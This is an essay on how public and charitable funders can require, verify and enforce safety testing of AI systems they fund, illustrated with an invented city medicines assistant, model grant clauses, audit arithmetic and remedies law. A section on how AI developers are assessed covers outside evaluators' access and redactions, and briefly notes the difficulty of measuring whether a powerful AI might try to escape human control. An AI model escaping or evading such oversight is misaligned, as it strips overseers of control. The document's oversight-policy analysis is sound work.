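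A foundation is still bound by its own contract, so it can't add a test after signing unless the grantee agrees. It must spend its money on charitable purposes. US tax law generally requires a foundation that funds a company to investigate the company first, sign a written agreement on the use of the money and collect reports. Grants to a city are usually exempt from these requirements. A foundation's sanctions are weaker too, because it can refuse to fund a grantee again but can't bar it from getting money from other funders.

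### The burden on applicants

The most serious practical objection is that paperwork drives away small applicants. A large university has an office that writes compliance plans, but a rural clinic may have only a nurse who works on grants one day a week. Bateyko and Levy found few notices with AI terms, so there is little experience for estimating how many applicants a testing condition would deter.

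Funders can avoid some of the burden by requiring a full testing plan only from the winners. Suppose 50 cities apply for five grants, and each spends 40 hours at $75 an hour on a full plan. The plans cost $150,000, of which the 45 losing cities spend $135,000. If applicants instead submit a half-page statement, which takes four hours, and the winners write the full plan before the funder releases the main payments, the total falls to $30,000. The Code of Federal Regulations similarly directs agencies to consider whether applicants must meet a requirement when they apply or only when they receive an award. The notice must still contain the limits and the likely cost.

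A separate testing budget helps small applicants more than simpler forms do, because they can't pay $60,000 and hope for reimbursement. A shared laboratory could reduce that amount. If ten cities each spend $20,000 of it on identical work, such as writing emergency scenarios and checking graders, the laboratory could do that work once and save them $180,000 in total. Each city would still need a sample of its own patients' questions. The shared questions would also need closer guarding, since one leak would spoil the test for all ten cities.

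Another objection is that reviewers may not understand the applications. FAS warns that applicants may exaggerate what their AI can do and that reviewers without expertise can choose badly. It recommends bringing in technical experts who move between agencies as consultants. They needn't stay for the whole competition, since one specialist who spends 20 minutes on each of the 50 half-page statements would finish in about 17 hours. Many people with the right knowledge work for model suppliers or advise them, so the funder has to ask about conflicts of interest.

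Researchers also object that requiring a pass mark at the start will favour dull projects. Someone exploring whether a language model can spot drug interactions doesn't yet know what the system will do, so they can't sensibly propose one. They are right about the timing, so the full duties should apply at deployment. A project that never goes beyond the laboratory would only have to give the funder a one-page description of its risks and promise to give notice before anyone outside the team uses the system. Like any exemption for research, this one should exclude models that could help someone build a pathogen.

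With these changes, I expect the remaining burden would be modest for a service like the medicines assistant but still too heavy for many grants under about $100,000.

### A model clause

The clause below is for the invented grant. Annex A contains the department's test procedure and its limits, and Annex B lists the events that require retesting.

1. This condition covers the medicines assistant, its later versions and any replacement that the Department offers to patients during the grant, whoever pays for the software.
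2. No patient, including a volunteer in a pilot, may use the assistant until the Funder has accepted the test report in writing.
3. The Department must plan and document the tests under ISO/IEC 42119-2:2025 and follow Annex A, which prevails if the two conflict. A later edition applies only if both parties agree in writing.
4. The Department must deliver the report at least 60 days before the planned launch. The report must identify the version tested and include every attempt, every failure and the uncertainty of each result. An assessor whom the Funder appoints may inspect all the records.
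5. Within 30 days, the Funder must accept the report or list its defects. It must accept a report that is complete, follows Annex A and shows that the assistant met every limit. If the Funder is late, the grant's end date moves by the same number of days.
6. The Funder will pay $60,000 for testing when it approves the test plan, and $200,000 for launching and running the service when it accepts the report. It will pay the other $740,000 at the milestones in the payment schedule.
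7. The Department's contract with the model's supplier must require 30 days' notice of any model change, access to the tested version until its replacement passes, and disclosure of safety test results. It must forbid the supplier to keep the test conversations or train on them.
8. The Department and the assessor must keep the test questions and patients' messages confidential. The Department must publish all scores, including failed attempts, before launch.
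9. The Funder may waive a test in writing before launch if it publishes the reason. It may not waive a limit on dangerous advice.
10. If the assistant misses a limit, the Department may repair it and test again with new questions. The $200,000 remains available until the grant ends.
11. The Department must repeat the tests that Annex B requires after each listed event. The Funder may suspend use of the assistant if either party finds a serious fault in a test.
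12. If the Department lets patients use the assistant without acceptance, it breaches this award and the Funder may refuse to pay the $200,000.

A federal agency would add the statute that authorises the condition and a reference to its general remedies. It would also print paragraphs 2, 5 and 6 in the funding notice, since those set out the duty, the route to acceptance and the money at stake.

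## Verifying that a grantee has complied

The model clause gives the funder 30 days to accept the department's test report or list its defects, and it lets an assessor inspect the records, but it doesn't specify how thorough either check must be. Conformity assessment, which is any procedure that shows whether a product or an organisation meets a standard, can range from a signature to a full retest in another laboratory.

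### From a signature to a retest

The costs and delays in this table are invented. They apply to the medicines assistant and come on top of the department's own tests.

| Form of checking | Cost | Delay | What it detects | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statement | $100 | A day | A grantee that is unwilling to sign | The signer is mistaken or lying |
| Submitted test report | $1,500 | A week | Missing tests and missed limits | The report omits a failed attempt or describes another version |
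| Review by the funder's experts | $4,000 | Two weeks | Weak methods and unsupported conclusions | The experts see only what the grantee wrote down |
| Outside assessment | $12,000 | Three weeks | Hidden attempts, lenient grading, the wrong version | The assessor depends on the grantee or examines too little |
| Retest by a government or accredited laboratory | $45,000 | Two months | Results that don't hold up | Few laboratories can do it, and they may repeat the test's own faults |

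The funder learns almost nothing about the assistant from a signed statement, but the statement still has some value because it makes a named person responsible. That person may then ask a colleague whether the tests really happened, and a false statement can bring penalties.

A test report can be accurate and still omit the main problem. Autischer and colleagues assessed an emotion-recognition system whose documents gave its accuracy as about 54% in choosing among four emotions. When the researchers tested the system, they found a problem that could not be learned from the documents: its confidence in its answers was only about 27%, barely above the 25% it would have if it rated all four emotions equally likely.

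The same study shows the weakness of self-assessment. The rebuilt system was right 68.19% of the time, above the 60% minimum, and the team concluded that it met the fairness criteria, even though it was right only 45.61% of the time for people aged 70 and over. The researchers reported this gap but did not fix it, because they couldn't find more data and elderly people weren't the main audience for the art installation that used the system. That reason may be good enough for an art installation, but they acknowledged that other uses would require a fix before certification.

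Expert reviewers can spot a conclusion that rests on too little evidence, which a clerk checking only that a report has a section on each risk would miss. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its model Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) points out that the model's scores on most of the relevant tests were too high to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

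Outside assessors can examine the system itself, not only the documents, but only within the scope they are given. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully.

A retest gives the most direct evidence, but the second result can differ from the first by chance. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, would fail a repeat of the 628-conversation test about 61% of the time. The laboratory should therefore check whether the two results differ by more than chance would explain, rather than apply the pass mark again.

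### Accredited laboratories, certifiers and auditors

Anyone can offer to assess an AI system. Accreditation is formal recognition that an assessor is competent and impartial. Accreditation bodies, such as ANAB in the United States and UKAS in Britain, grant it. Their experts visit the assessor, watch it work and return at intervals.

ISO/IEC 17025 covers testing and calibration laboratories. A laboratory must show that its staff are competent, its methods are valid for their purpose, and it can estimate the uncertainty of its results. It must also check its results against other laboratories' where it can. ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products, processes and services. They may use a laboratory's results, but someone who took no part in the evaluation must decide whether to certify. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, covers bodies that audit AI management systems against ISO/IEC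 42001. It adds to the general rules for management-system auditors, for example by setting requirements on their knowledge of AI.

Accreditation applies only to a stated scope. A laboratory with ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation for testing electric kettles has not shown that it can test a chatbot. The invented department wrote its own test of medicines advice, so the funder is unlikely to find a laboratory already accredited for it, and adding it to a laboratory's scope could take longer than the grant allows. A small funder can still apply the main requirements of these standards by asking a candidate to show relevant experience, declare its conflicts of interest and have a second person review its conclusions.

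The funder also has to check what a certificate covers. An auditor can award an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without testing the assistant. A product certificate should be based on tests of the product, but those tests cover only one version.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an offering from an American accountants' institute and a company called AIUC that combines an examination of an organisation's controls with technical tests of its AI agents. Testers repeat the technical tests every quarter. These tests are more useful than the controls examination to a funder worried about dangerous answers, because a supplier may change the model several times a year.

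### The US defence contractors

The United States has already tried relying on signatures as assurance that defence contractors meet a technical standard. Contractors hold sensitive but unclassified information, such as drawings of aircraft parts, on their own computers. From the end of 2017, Defense Department contracts required them to protect it by meeting the 110 security requirements in NIST Special Publication 800-171. In practice, a contractor vouched for its own compliance by accepting the contract.

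The department's inspector general published five audits between 2018 and 2023 that found contractors applying the requirements inconsistently. Some faults were basic, such as weak passwords and unfixed network vulnerabilities. The audits didn't measure what share of all contractors fell short, but they showed that a signed contract was poor evidence of security.

In late 2020 the department began requiring contractors to calculate and submit a score. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it hasn't met, so the score can fall to −203. Officials could then compare scores, but in most cases contractors still calculated them on their own.

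The next step was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which the department completed in two rules, in 2024 and 2025. Its checks are stricter for companies that handle more sensitive information. Companies at the lowest level assess themselves every year. Most of those with more sensitive information need an outside assessment every three years, and government assessors examine the few at the highest level. The department estimated that about 77,000 of some 221,000 companies would need outside certification and about 1,500 would need a government assessment.

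The department estimated that outside certification would cost a small company nearly $105,000 over three years, compared with about $37,000 for self-assessment at the same level. These figures exclude the cost of the security itself because the companies were already supposed to have it. A contractor that had reported its security truthfully therefore had to pay about $68,000 more because others had misreported theirs, or might have.

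The new contract terms took effect on November 10, 2025, at first requiring mainly self-assessment. Under the schedule, outside certification becomes the normal requirement for new contracts involving the more sensitive information from November 10, 2026, and full coverage is due in November 2028. Certifying 77,000 companies every three years requires roughly 490 assessments a week, so a shortage of assessors could delay contractors that meet the requirements.

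Routine outside certification came almost nine years after the original deadline, so an AI funder has reason to reserve the right to inspect from the first award. The example also supports matching the depth of checking to the risk. The comparison is limited because most of the 110 requirements concern things an assessor can see, such as whether a login needs a second code, and these are easier to check than an AI system's rate of dangerous answers.

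### How AI developers are checked now

A grantee will usually depend on a large developer's model, so the checks on developers affect how much testing the grantee has to take on trust. These checks differ mainly in what assessors may see and who decides what the public may read.

In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had renegotiated earlier partnerships. According to NIST, the agreements allow the government to evaluate models before release and to assess them afterwards. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and some testing can happen in classified environments. The announcement doesn't commit anyone to publishing the results. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* quotes an executive of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, praising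 CAISI for working with companies "on a voluntary basis".

Private evaluators have tested some models before release for years. OpenAI has used them since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. Evaluators have since gained deeper access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers shared their most capable internal models, those models' unedited written reasoning, and private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company as a whole rather than a single product, but it could disclose non-public information only with the companies' approval.

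In October, Anthropic went further by giving METR staff what it calls employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. METR publishes its own findings, but Anthropic can require redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

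The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more companies in less detail. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed it on September 29. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board that receives the reports. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding.

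In early December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. They "will aim" to hold the board committee's first compliance review by the same January date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company can therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor before any auditing has begun.

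| Arrangement | What assessors can see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Models before and after release, often with safeguards reduced or removed | No announced duty to publish |
| METR's exercise in early 2026 | Internal models, their written reasoning and private company information | METR writes, and developers approve non-public details |
| METR inside Anthropic | Internal tools and data, from company computers | METR publishes, and Anthropic can redact |
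| Assessors inside OpenAI | Whatever the agreed scope allows | Assessors publish, and OpenAI can redact and ask for delays |
| White House accord | Not defined | Auditors report to a committee of the company's board |

METR's first major assessment under these conditions shows how much redaction matters. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, with some 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose the removal, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

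The access still produced findings that outsiders couldn't have reached. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate of just under two and said a figure above two was plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The public now knows that a well-informed outsider disagreed with the company about the threshold, but can't judge who was right.

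### When the assessed company chooses the assessor

In private auditing, the company under assessment usually picks and pays the assessor, so an assessor that finds too many faults may lose the next contract. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) lists fewer conflicts of interest as a possible benefit of outside assessment over internal review, but paying for a favourable opinion would bring the conflict back.

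Desai correctly objects that the White House accord doesn't define who may conduct the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both comply, one with a thorough examination and the other with a narrow review by the firm that designed its controls. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would profit from stricter rules.

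Refusing payment does not make an evaluator fully independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR took no money for its assessment, though it did accept free use of Anthropic's models. It has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) argues that it is not, because an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw, METR has too few people, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

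METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic in public is evidence against the claim that it is captive. The objection that it lacks authority is harder to answer. METR is well placed to observe, but it can only publish what is left after redaction, whereas a bank supervisor can order a bank to change its behaviour.

There is good evidence from pollution control that changing who hires the auditor changes what the auditor reports. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was often above. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others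 recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, it is hard to tell how much each contributed. A judgement about an AI model is also harder to recheck than a reading from a chimney.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a similar system for AI, in which a federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, fund them through fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. This would go further than the US rules for company accounts, under which an independent board oversees auditors but each company chooses its own. Assigning auditors is the best part of the plan, because an auditor would no longer need to please a developer to get more work. The plan's main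 weakness is that joining is voluntary, so a developer with something to hide can stay out unless a law, customer or funder requires it to join. The plan also needs Congress to act.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a more basic objection, that it is too early to audit some claims. No settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standard claims about this risk that an auditor could verify. An auditor could therefore offer little more than an opinion, and if the evidence stays secret, other researchers can't help develop better methods. Like the doubts about binding tests, this objection is much weaker for a narrow harm that experts can count, such as dangerous advice about medicines.

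A grant has an advantage over most of these arrangements because the funder can choose the assessor and pay it directly. But the funder isn't neutral either, since it may want its programme to look successful. Publishing the assessor's conclusions, including any the funder rejected, would make it harder for the funder to hide a bad result.

### How many grantees to audit

A funder with many grantees may be unable to afford an outside assessment of each. If a share *p* of them haven't complied, and it audits *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one is

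1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The arithmetic is the same as for the zero-failure test. If 10% of grantees haven't complied, the chance that 29 audits miss all of them is 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%, so the funder has a 95% chance of finding at least one. The formula assumes a very large programme. In a programme of 200 grantees, with none audited twice, 27 audits would be enough, but 29 is a convenient rule that works for any size.

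A 95% chance of finding one offender is a modest achievement, as the figures for 200 grantees show.

| Share that haven't complied | Audits for a 95% chance of finding one | Each grantee's chance of an audit | Offenders in the programme | Offenders found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 7% | 40 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 29 | 14.5% | 20 | 2.9 |
| 5% | 59 | 29.5% | 10 | 3.0 |

With 29 audits, the funder will probably discover that some grantees have not complied, but about 17 of the 20 that haven't will go undetected. If all 17 run medicines assistants, patients in 17 cities will be using one that nobody has shown to be compliant. If the audits find no failures, that supports the claim that fewer than 10% of grantees have failed to comply, but not that all of them have complied.

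The calculation assumes that an audit always detects non-compliance. If audits detect it only 70% of the time, each audit of a random grantee has a 7% chance of finding an offender, and the funder needs 42 audits instead of 29. A few thorough audits can therefore be more useful than many quick ones.

Random audits are also a weak deterrent when the chance of one is low. Skipping the tests would save the invented department $120,000 in testing and delay. If it faces a 14.5% chance of an audit and cares only about money, it will run the tests only if getting caught would cost it more than about $828,000, over four times the $200,000 that the grant holds back. If the funder checks every grantee, a loss of just over $120,000 is enough.

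With grants of this size, the funder can afford to check every city. At $12,000 each, 200 outside assessments would cost $2.4 million, or 1.2% of a $200 million programme, while 29 would cost $348,000. The saving is too small to justify leaving most cities unchecked before launch. Random audits make more sense for low-risk systems, and for duties that continue after launch, such as repeating the tests when the supplier changes the model.

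The funder should draw the random sample after grantees have submitted their reports, so that nobody knows in advance who will be audited. It can also audit grantees that seem risky, for instance those with a new supplier or suspiciously perfect scores. These targeted audits will probably find non-compliance more often, but the funder has to count them separately, because only the random audits can be used to estimate how common non-compliance is across the programme.

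### The assessor's visit to the health department

The hypothetical funder appoints a retired hospital pharmacist and a software tester, and pays them $12,000 from its own budget. Neither has worked for the department or the model's supplier. The funder does not appoint the pharmacy school, though it would be convenient, because the school helped check the department's test and would be judging its own work.

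The two assessors have three weeks and do four things:

- **Confirm the version.** They compare the model version, instructions, filters and database date in the report with those behind the page that patients will use.
- **Look for missing attempts.** The report accounts for 2,600 conversations, including rehearsals. If the supplier's usage records show about 4,500, the department may have run a whole extra round of 1,884 and left it out.
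- **Check the sample.** They repeat the random draw from last year's messages and see whether the same ones come up. If awkward questions have disappeared, the department must explain why.
- **Grade again.** The pharmacist regrades 300 of the 1,884 conversations, chosen at random, without seeing the panel's verdicts.

If the panel had passed 20 dangerous answers as safe, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 97% of the time, compared with about 81% for a sample of 150. The larger sample costs $4,500 at the usual $15 a conversation, and the remaining $7,500 pays for five days of the assessors' time.

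The assessors send their report to the funder and the department on the same day, so that neither can ask for changes before the other has read it. The funder then has nine of its 30 days left to accept the report or list its defects.

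## Responding when a grantee does not comply

Suppose the assessors find that the supplier has records of about 4,500 test conversations, but the department reported only 2,600. There could be an innocent explanation, such as a trial run by the supplier's engineers. The department may have failed a full round, repaired the assistant, passed the next round and carelessly reported only the second. Or someone may have hidden the failure on purpose. The funder needs to find out which happened before it decides what to do about the funding.

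### Separating failure from misconduct

| Situation | First response | Effect on the $200,000 held back |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant failed and the department reported it | Repair, then a retest with new questions | It stays available |
| The report is late or the test was poor | A written list of defects and a deadline | It waits until the department corrects them |
| The department ran no test | No launch, or an immediate halt if patients are already using the assistant | The funder withholds it |
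| The report is false | No patient use, and an investigation that starts by securing the records | The funder refuses it and considers ending the grant |

A department in the first row hasn't broken any rule. It promised to test the assistant, report the result and keep patients away until the assistant passed, and it did all three.

Punishing that department would encourage others to hide their results. Suppose a department permanently lost the $200,000 after a failed test, and assessors caught 70% of concealed failures. An honest department would get nothing, while one that hid the failure would keep the money 30% of the time, for an average of $60,000. Under the model clause, the honest department can repair the assistant instead. If the repair takes two months at $20,000 a month, grading a new round costs $28,260, and the repaired version passes, the department still nets $131,740.

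Some assistants will never pass the tests. The funder and the department can then agree to end the grant, as federal rules allow, without accusing anyone of misconduct.

### The federal remedies in order of severity

When a grantee breaks the terms, eCFR's *§ 200.339 Remedies for noncompliance* allows a US agency to add conditions. The agency may use stronger remedies once it determines that conditions can't solve the problem.

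1. **Added conditions.** Under section 200.208, the agency can ask for more frequent reports, for example, or refuse permission to start the next phase until it sees acceptable work. This is usually enough for a late or poor test.
2. **Withheld payments.** The agency stops paying until the grantee corrects the fault.
3. **Disallowed costs.** The agency refuses to pay for the activity that broke the terms. This suits a grant that reimburses spending better than a fixed amount award.
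4. **Suspension or termination.** The agency can stop all or part of the grant. It could end the assistant, for instance, and keep paying for the pharmacist's telephone line.
5. **No further money for the project.** The agency can refuse to continue the funding or to make a new award for the same project or programme.
6. **Exclusion.** Debarment shuts an organisation out of federal awards across the government, generally for up to three years.

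When an agency terminates a grant for a material breach, it must record the termination in SAM.gov, a government database that other agencies can see. Under eCFR's *§ 200.340 Termination*, the agency must wait to record it until the grantee has exhausted its appeals or let 30 days pass without saying that it will appeal. For a city that depends on federal grants, this record could do more damage than losing the $200,000.

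### False certifications

The False Claims Act imposes triple damages for claims made with reckless disregard for the truth, as well as for deliberate lies. In *Cook County v. Chandler* (2003), a case about a research grant to a county hospital, the Supreme Court held that people can sue local governments, including cities, under the Act.

A recent university case shows how this works for a technical standard. The Justice Department's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000* announced a settlement in September 2025 over cybersecurity in military research. The government alleged that a laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology ran no anti-virus software until December 2021, and that the university sent the Defense Department a false campus-wide score of 98 out of 110. According to the government, the university had no campus-wide computer system, and the score was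 for a "fictitious" environment that didn't match any system covered by the contracts.

Two former members of the university's cybersecurity team started the case. The Act lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers, and the two received $201,250. This matters for AI testing because testers are the people most likely to know that a round of conversations is missing.

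The settlement is a weak deterrent on its own. Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech ‘Worked Hard to Educate’ DOJ* (2025) puts the payments under the two contracts at more than $30 million. The university's research corporation settled for less than 3% of that, three years after the lawsuit began, and the government didn't require it to improve its security. Georgia Tech denied the allegations, and no court found it liable. It had argued that the work was basic research, exempt from some of the security rules, which is another reason for a grant to specify what its testing condition covers.

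Other cases have cost more. Pennsylvania State University paid $1.25 million in 2024 without admitting liability. A defence contractor and the company that had taken over its cybersecurity business settled for $8.4 million in May 2025, according to Mayer Brown (2026). A department whose AI supplier changes hands should therefore make sure the new owner takes on the previous owner's commitments.

### Do funders withhold money?

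FAS quotes a finding that agencies take money back for procedural faults but "almost never withhold federal funds" when grantees break the substantive requirements of their grant statutes. This is understandable, since proving that a service is bad takes more expertise than proving that a receipt is missing. Cutting off a clinic's grant also hurts its patients.

Open-access rules, which require researchers to make their papers free to read, are a useful test of whether withholding money works. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, both had such rules for years before enforcing them.

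Wellcome introduced its open-access rule in October 2005. Compliance was only about 50% in late 2011, according to Danny Kingsley, the Australian National University's manager of scholarly communications, quoted in The Conversation. The Economist's *Academic publishing* put it at 55% shortly before Wellcome acted. In June 2012 Wellcome announced that it would withhold the final payment on a grant if the resulting papers weren't in a public repository within six months. It would also ignore those papers when judging the researcher's later applications, according to Research Professional News. Physics Today's *Funding agencies punish researchers who don’t comply with open-access policy* (2014) reports that Wellcome withheld 63 payments in about a year and that compliance rose.

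Compliance with NIH's public access policy seemed to be levelling off in 2012 (Poynder, 2012). *Examining the Impact of the National Institutes of Health Public Access Policy* found that 72.4% of the NIH-funded articles from 2009 in its sample had reached the repository. NIH began delaying grant money in July 2013. According to *Public Funding and Open Access to Research*, researchers submitted an average of 5,158 papers a month in 2012, 7,931 in 2013 and 7,057 in 2014. The 2014 figure is 37% higher than the 2012 figure. Some of the 2013 peak probably came from researchers uploading old papers to get their money released.

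*Top health research funders’ guidance on selecting journals for funded research* reports that by 2016, 90% of the papers each funder supported were free to read. This figure isn't directly comparable with Wellcome's earlier 55%, because it counts papers that were free anywhere, not only those that met Wellcome's deadline.

Open access was also becoming more common, and Britain's research councils were planning to tighten their own rules. Both funders had repositories and told researchers or journals to use them. Some failures were the publishers' fault, and withholding a researcher's grant wouldn't fix those. Information Today's *Wellcome Trust warns publishers over OA failings* reports that Wellcome and five other funders had paid publishers more than £765,000 for almost 400 articles that never appeared in the repository.

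A comparison across funders shows a similar pattern, but it can't separate the effect of enforcement from that of infrastructure either. Larivière and Sugimoto's 2018 analysis in *Nature*, excerpted by infoDOCKET (2018), covered 1.3 million papers from 12 funders. The share that was free to read ranged from around 90% for NIH and Wellcome to 23% for a Canadian social science council. The funders with low rates had both weaker enforcement and less infrastructure. A repository alone wasn't enough, since Canada's health research funder had its own and only 55% of its papers were free to read in 2016. *Do authors of research funded by the Canadian Institutes of Health Research*, a study of the same funder, recommends both sanctions and a database that links grants to papers.

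The evidence suggests that withholding money helps, though nobody can say how much of the rise it caused. It also suggests that funders will use a sanction when compliance is easy to check and the penalty is easy to lift. Wellcome and NIH could see whether a paper was in the repository, and a researcher could often release the money by uploading it. An AI testing condition is harder to check, since a grantee can submit a report that is wrong. But the funder can still pay only once the grantee has done the work, and end any delay as soon as the grantee fixes the problem.

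### What it costs to skip the test

The hypothetical funder could pay the whole grant in advance and punish offenders later. If it audits 14.5% of grantees, sanctions half of those it catches, and takes back $200,000 each time, the expected cost of skipping the test is

0.145 × 0.5 × $200,000 = $14,500

The test costs $60,000, so a department that cares only about money gains $45,500 by skipping it. The table compares this with other ways to enforce the condition, assuming every audit detects a missing test.

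| Enforcement | Expected loss from skipping | Result of skipping a $60,000 test | Result if skipping also avoids a $60,000 delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit 14.5% of grantees and sanction half of offenders found | $14,500 | Gains $45,500 | Gains $105,500 |
| Audit 14.5% and sanction every offender found | $29,000 | Gains $31,000 | Gains $91,000 |
| Check every grantee and sanction half of offenders | $100,000 | Loses $40,000 | Gains $20,000 |
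| Hold back $200,000 until the funder accepts a report | $200,000 | Loses $140,000 | Loses $80,000 |

Raising the sanction wouldn't fix the first arrangement. The sanction would have to exceed about $828,000 to outweigh the $60,000 cost of the test, and about $1.66 million, which is more than the whole grant, to outweigh the delay as well.

Withholding money works better than trying to recover it after payment because it makes the loss certain. It also prevents a reluctant official from letting the department keep the money by doing nothing, since the official has to act before the department gets anything.

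Holding back the $200,000 may not be enough to deter false reports. A department that invents its results saves $120,000 in testing and delay. If the assessors catch 70% of such reports, it loses $140,000 on average, only $20,000 more than it saves. If they catch fewer than 60%, it loses less on average than it saves. The heavy penalties, such as exclusion and liability under the False Claims Act, should therefore be kept for false reports.

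### The danger of too much discretion

So far this section has discussed funders that do too little, but since 2025 grantees in the United States have had more reason to worry about funders that do too much. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Trump administration has terminated billions of dollars' worth of grants, often because they didn't match its policies rather than because the grantee had broken a rule.

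The Congressional Research Service's *The Uniform Grants Regulation* (2026) explains that the 2013 Uniform Guidance let an agency end a grant on its own initiative only if the grantee had failed to comply. The 2020 and 2024 versions also allowed this for grants that no longer serve "program goals or agency priorities".

Grantees sued, with mixed results. Some courts blocked terminations, partly because of the Uniform Guidance, according to The Daily Signal's *House Weighs Senate Funding Bill*. But in two emergency rulings in 2025, *Department of Education v. California* and *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*, the Supreme Court let the government withhold the money while the cases continued, because claims over terminated grants probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. That court mainly awards money, so a grantee that wins there may be paid long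 after its project has closed.

The rewrite that OMB proposed in May 2026 would again widen agencies' power to end grants. An agency could terminate a grant whenever it decided that doing so was in its interest, and could also order a temporary halt. OMB (2026) argues that agencies have long been able to cancel contracts this way and shouldn't have to keep paying for projects that no longer serve the public well. It adds that priorities and facts change during a grant, so better screening at the start can't remove the need to end some grants early. Grantees would know the risk when they signed, get a brief explanation of any termination and generally recover allowable costs up to that date.

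*Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that OMB received 496,769 comments on the federal grant rule, and that an AI analysis of about 51,000 of them found 94% opposed. Advocacy groups had organised much of the opposition, so the percentage doesn't measure public opinion. Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, objected to letting agencies end discretionary grants at any time without an appeal, according to *Sen. Collins Asks OMB to Withdraw Parts of Grant Rule* (University of Washington). The head of a medical research group pointed out that patients in a cancelled clinical trial would have taken risks for nothing.

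OMB says the existing rules don't require hearings for discretionary terminations either. *OMB Calls for More Agency Discretion To Terminate Awards* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, reads the current text as giving grantees appeal rights that the proposal would remove. Either way, an agency that suspects a false test report would be tempted to end the grant "in its interest," because it wouldn't have to prove anything. An innocent department would lose its money without a hearing, and a dishonest one would avoid an entry in SAM.gov, because the proposal wouldn't require agencies to record discretionary terminations there.

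A broad power to cancel grants also weakens the incentive to test. The $200,000 outweighs the department's $120,000 cost of testing and delay only if the department expects to receive it. If the department sees a 40% chance that the agency will cancel the grant first for unrelated reasons, the expected value of the money falls to $120,000, which only equals the cost and leaves no financial incentive to test.

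Three other changes would affect a testing condition directly:

- **Fixed amount awards:** OMB would abolish them for new grants. The medicines grant would then have to reimburse costs, and the agency would need an added condition to hold back the launch until it had accepted the report.
- **New conditions during a grant:** An agency could add them more easily, but it could give the grantee as little as 15 days to comply, which is too short for a proper test.
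- **Reports of fraud:** Inspectors general would have to pass a grantee's own disclosure of credible evidence of fraud to federal prosecutors within 10 days. This would speed up serious cases, but it could also make a department's lawyers slower to admit that someone had altered a test report.

Congress has blocked the rule, and any substantially similar one, through December 11, 2026. As of December 7, lawmakers were still negotiating a funding bill that could extend the block, and OMB hadn't said when it would finish reviewing comments, according to *The Year-End Pile-Up* by the Stand Up for Science Foundation, which campaigns against the proposal. If the block lapses, OMB can publish a final rule when it is ready, but the rule generally couldn't take effect until 30 days later, which would be mid-January 2027 at the earliest.

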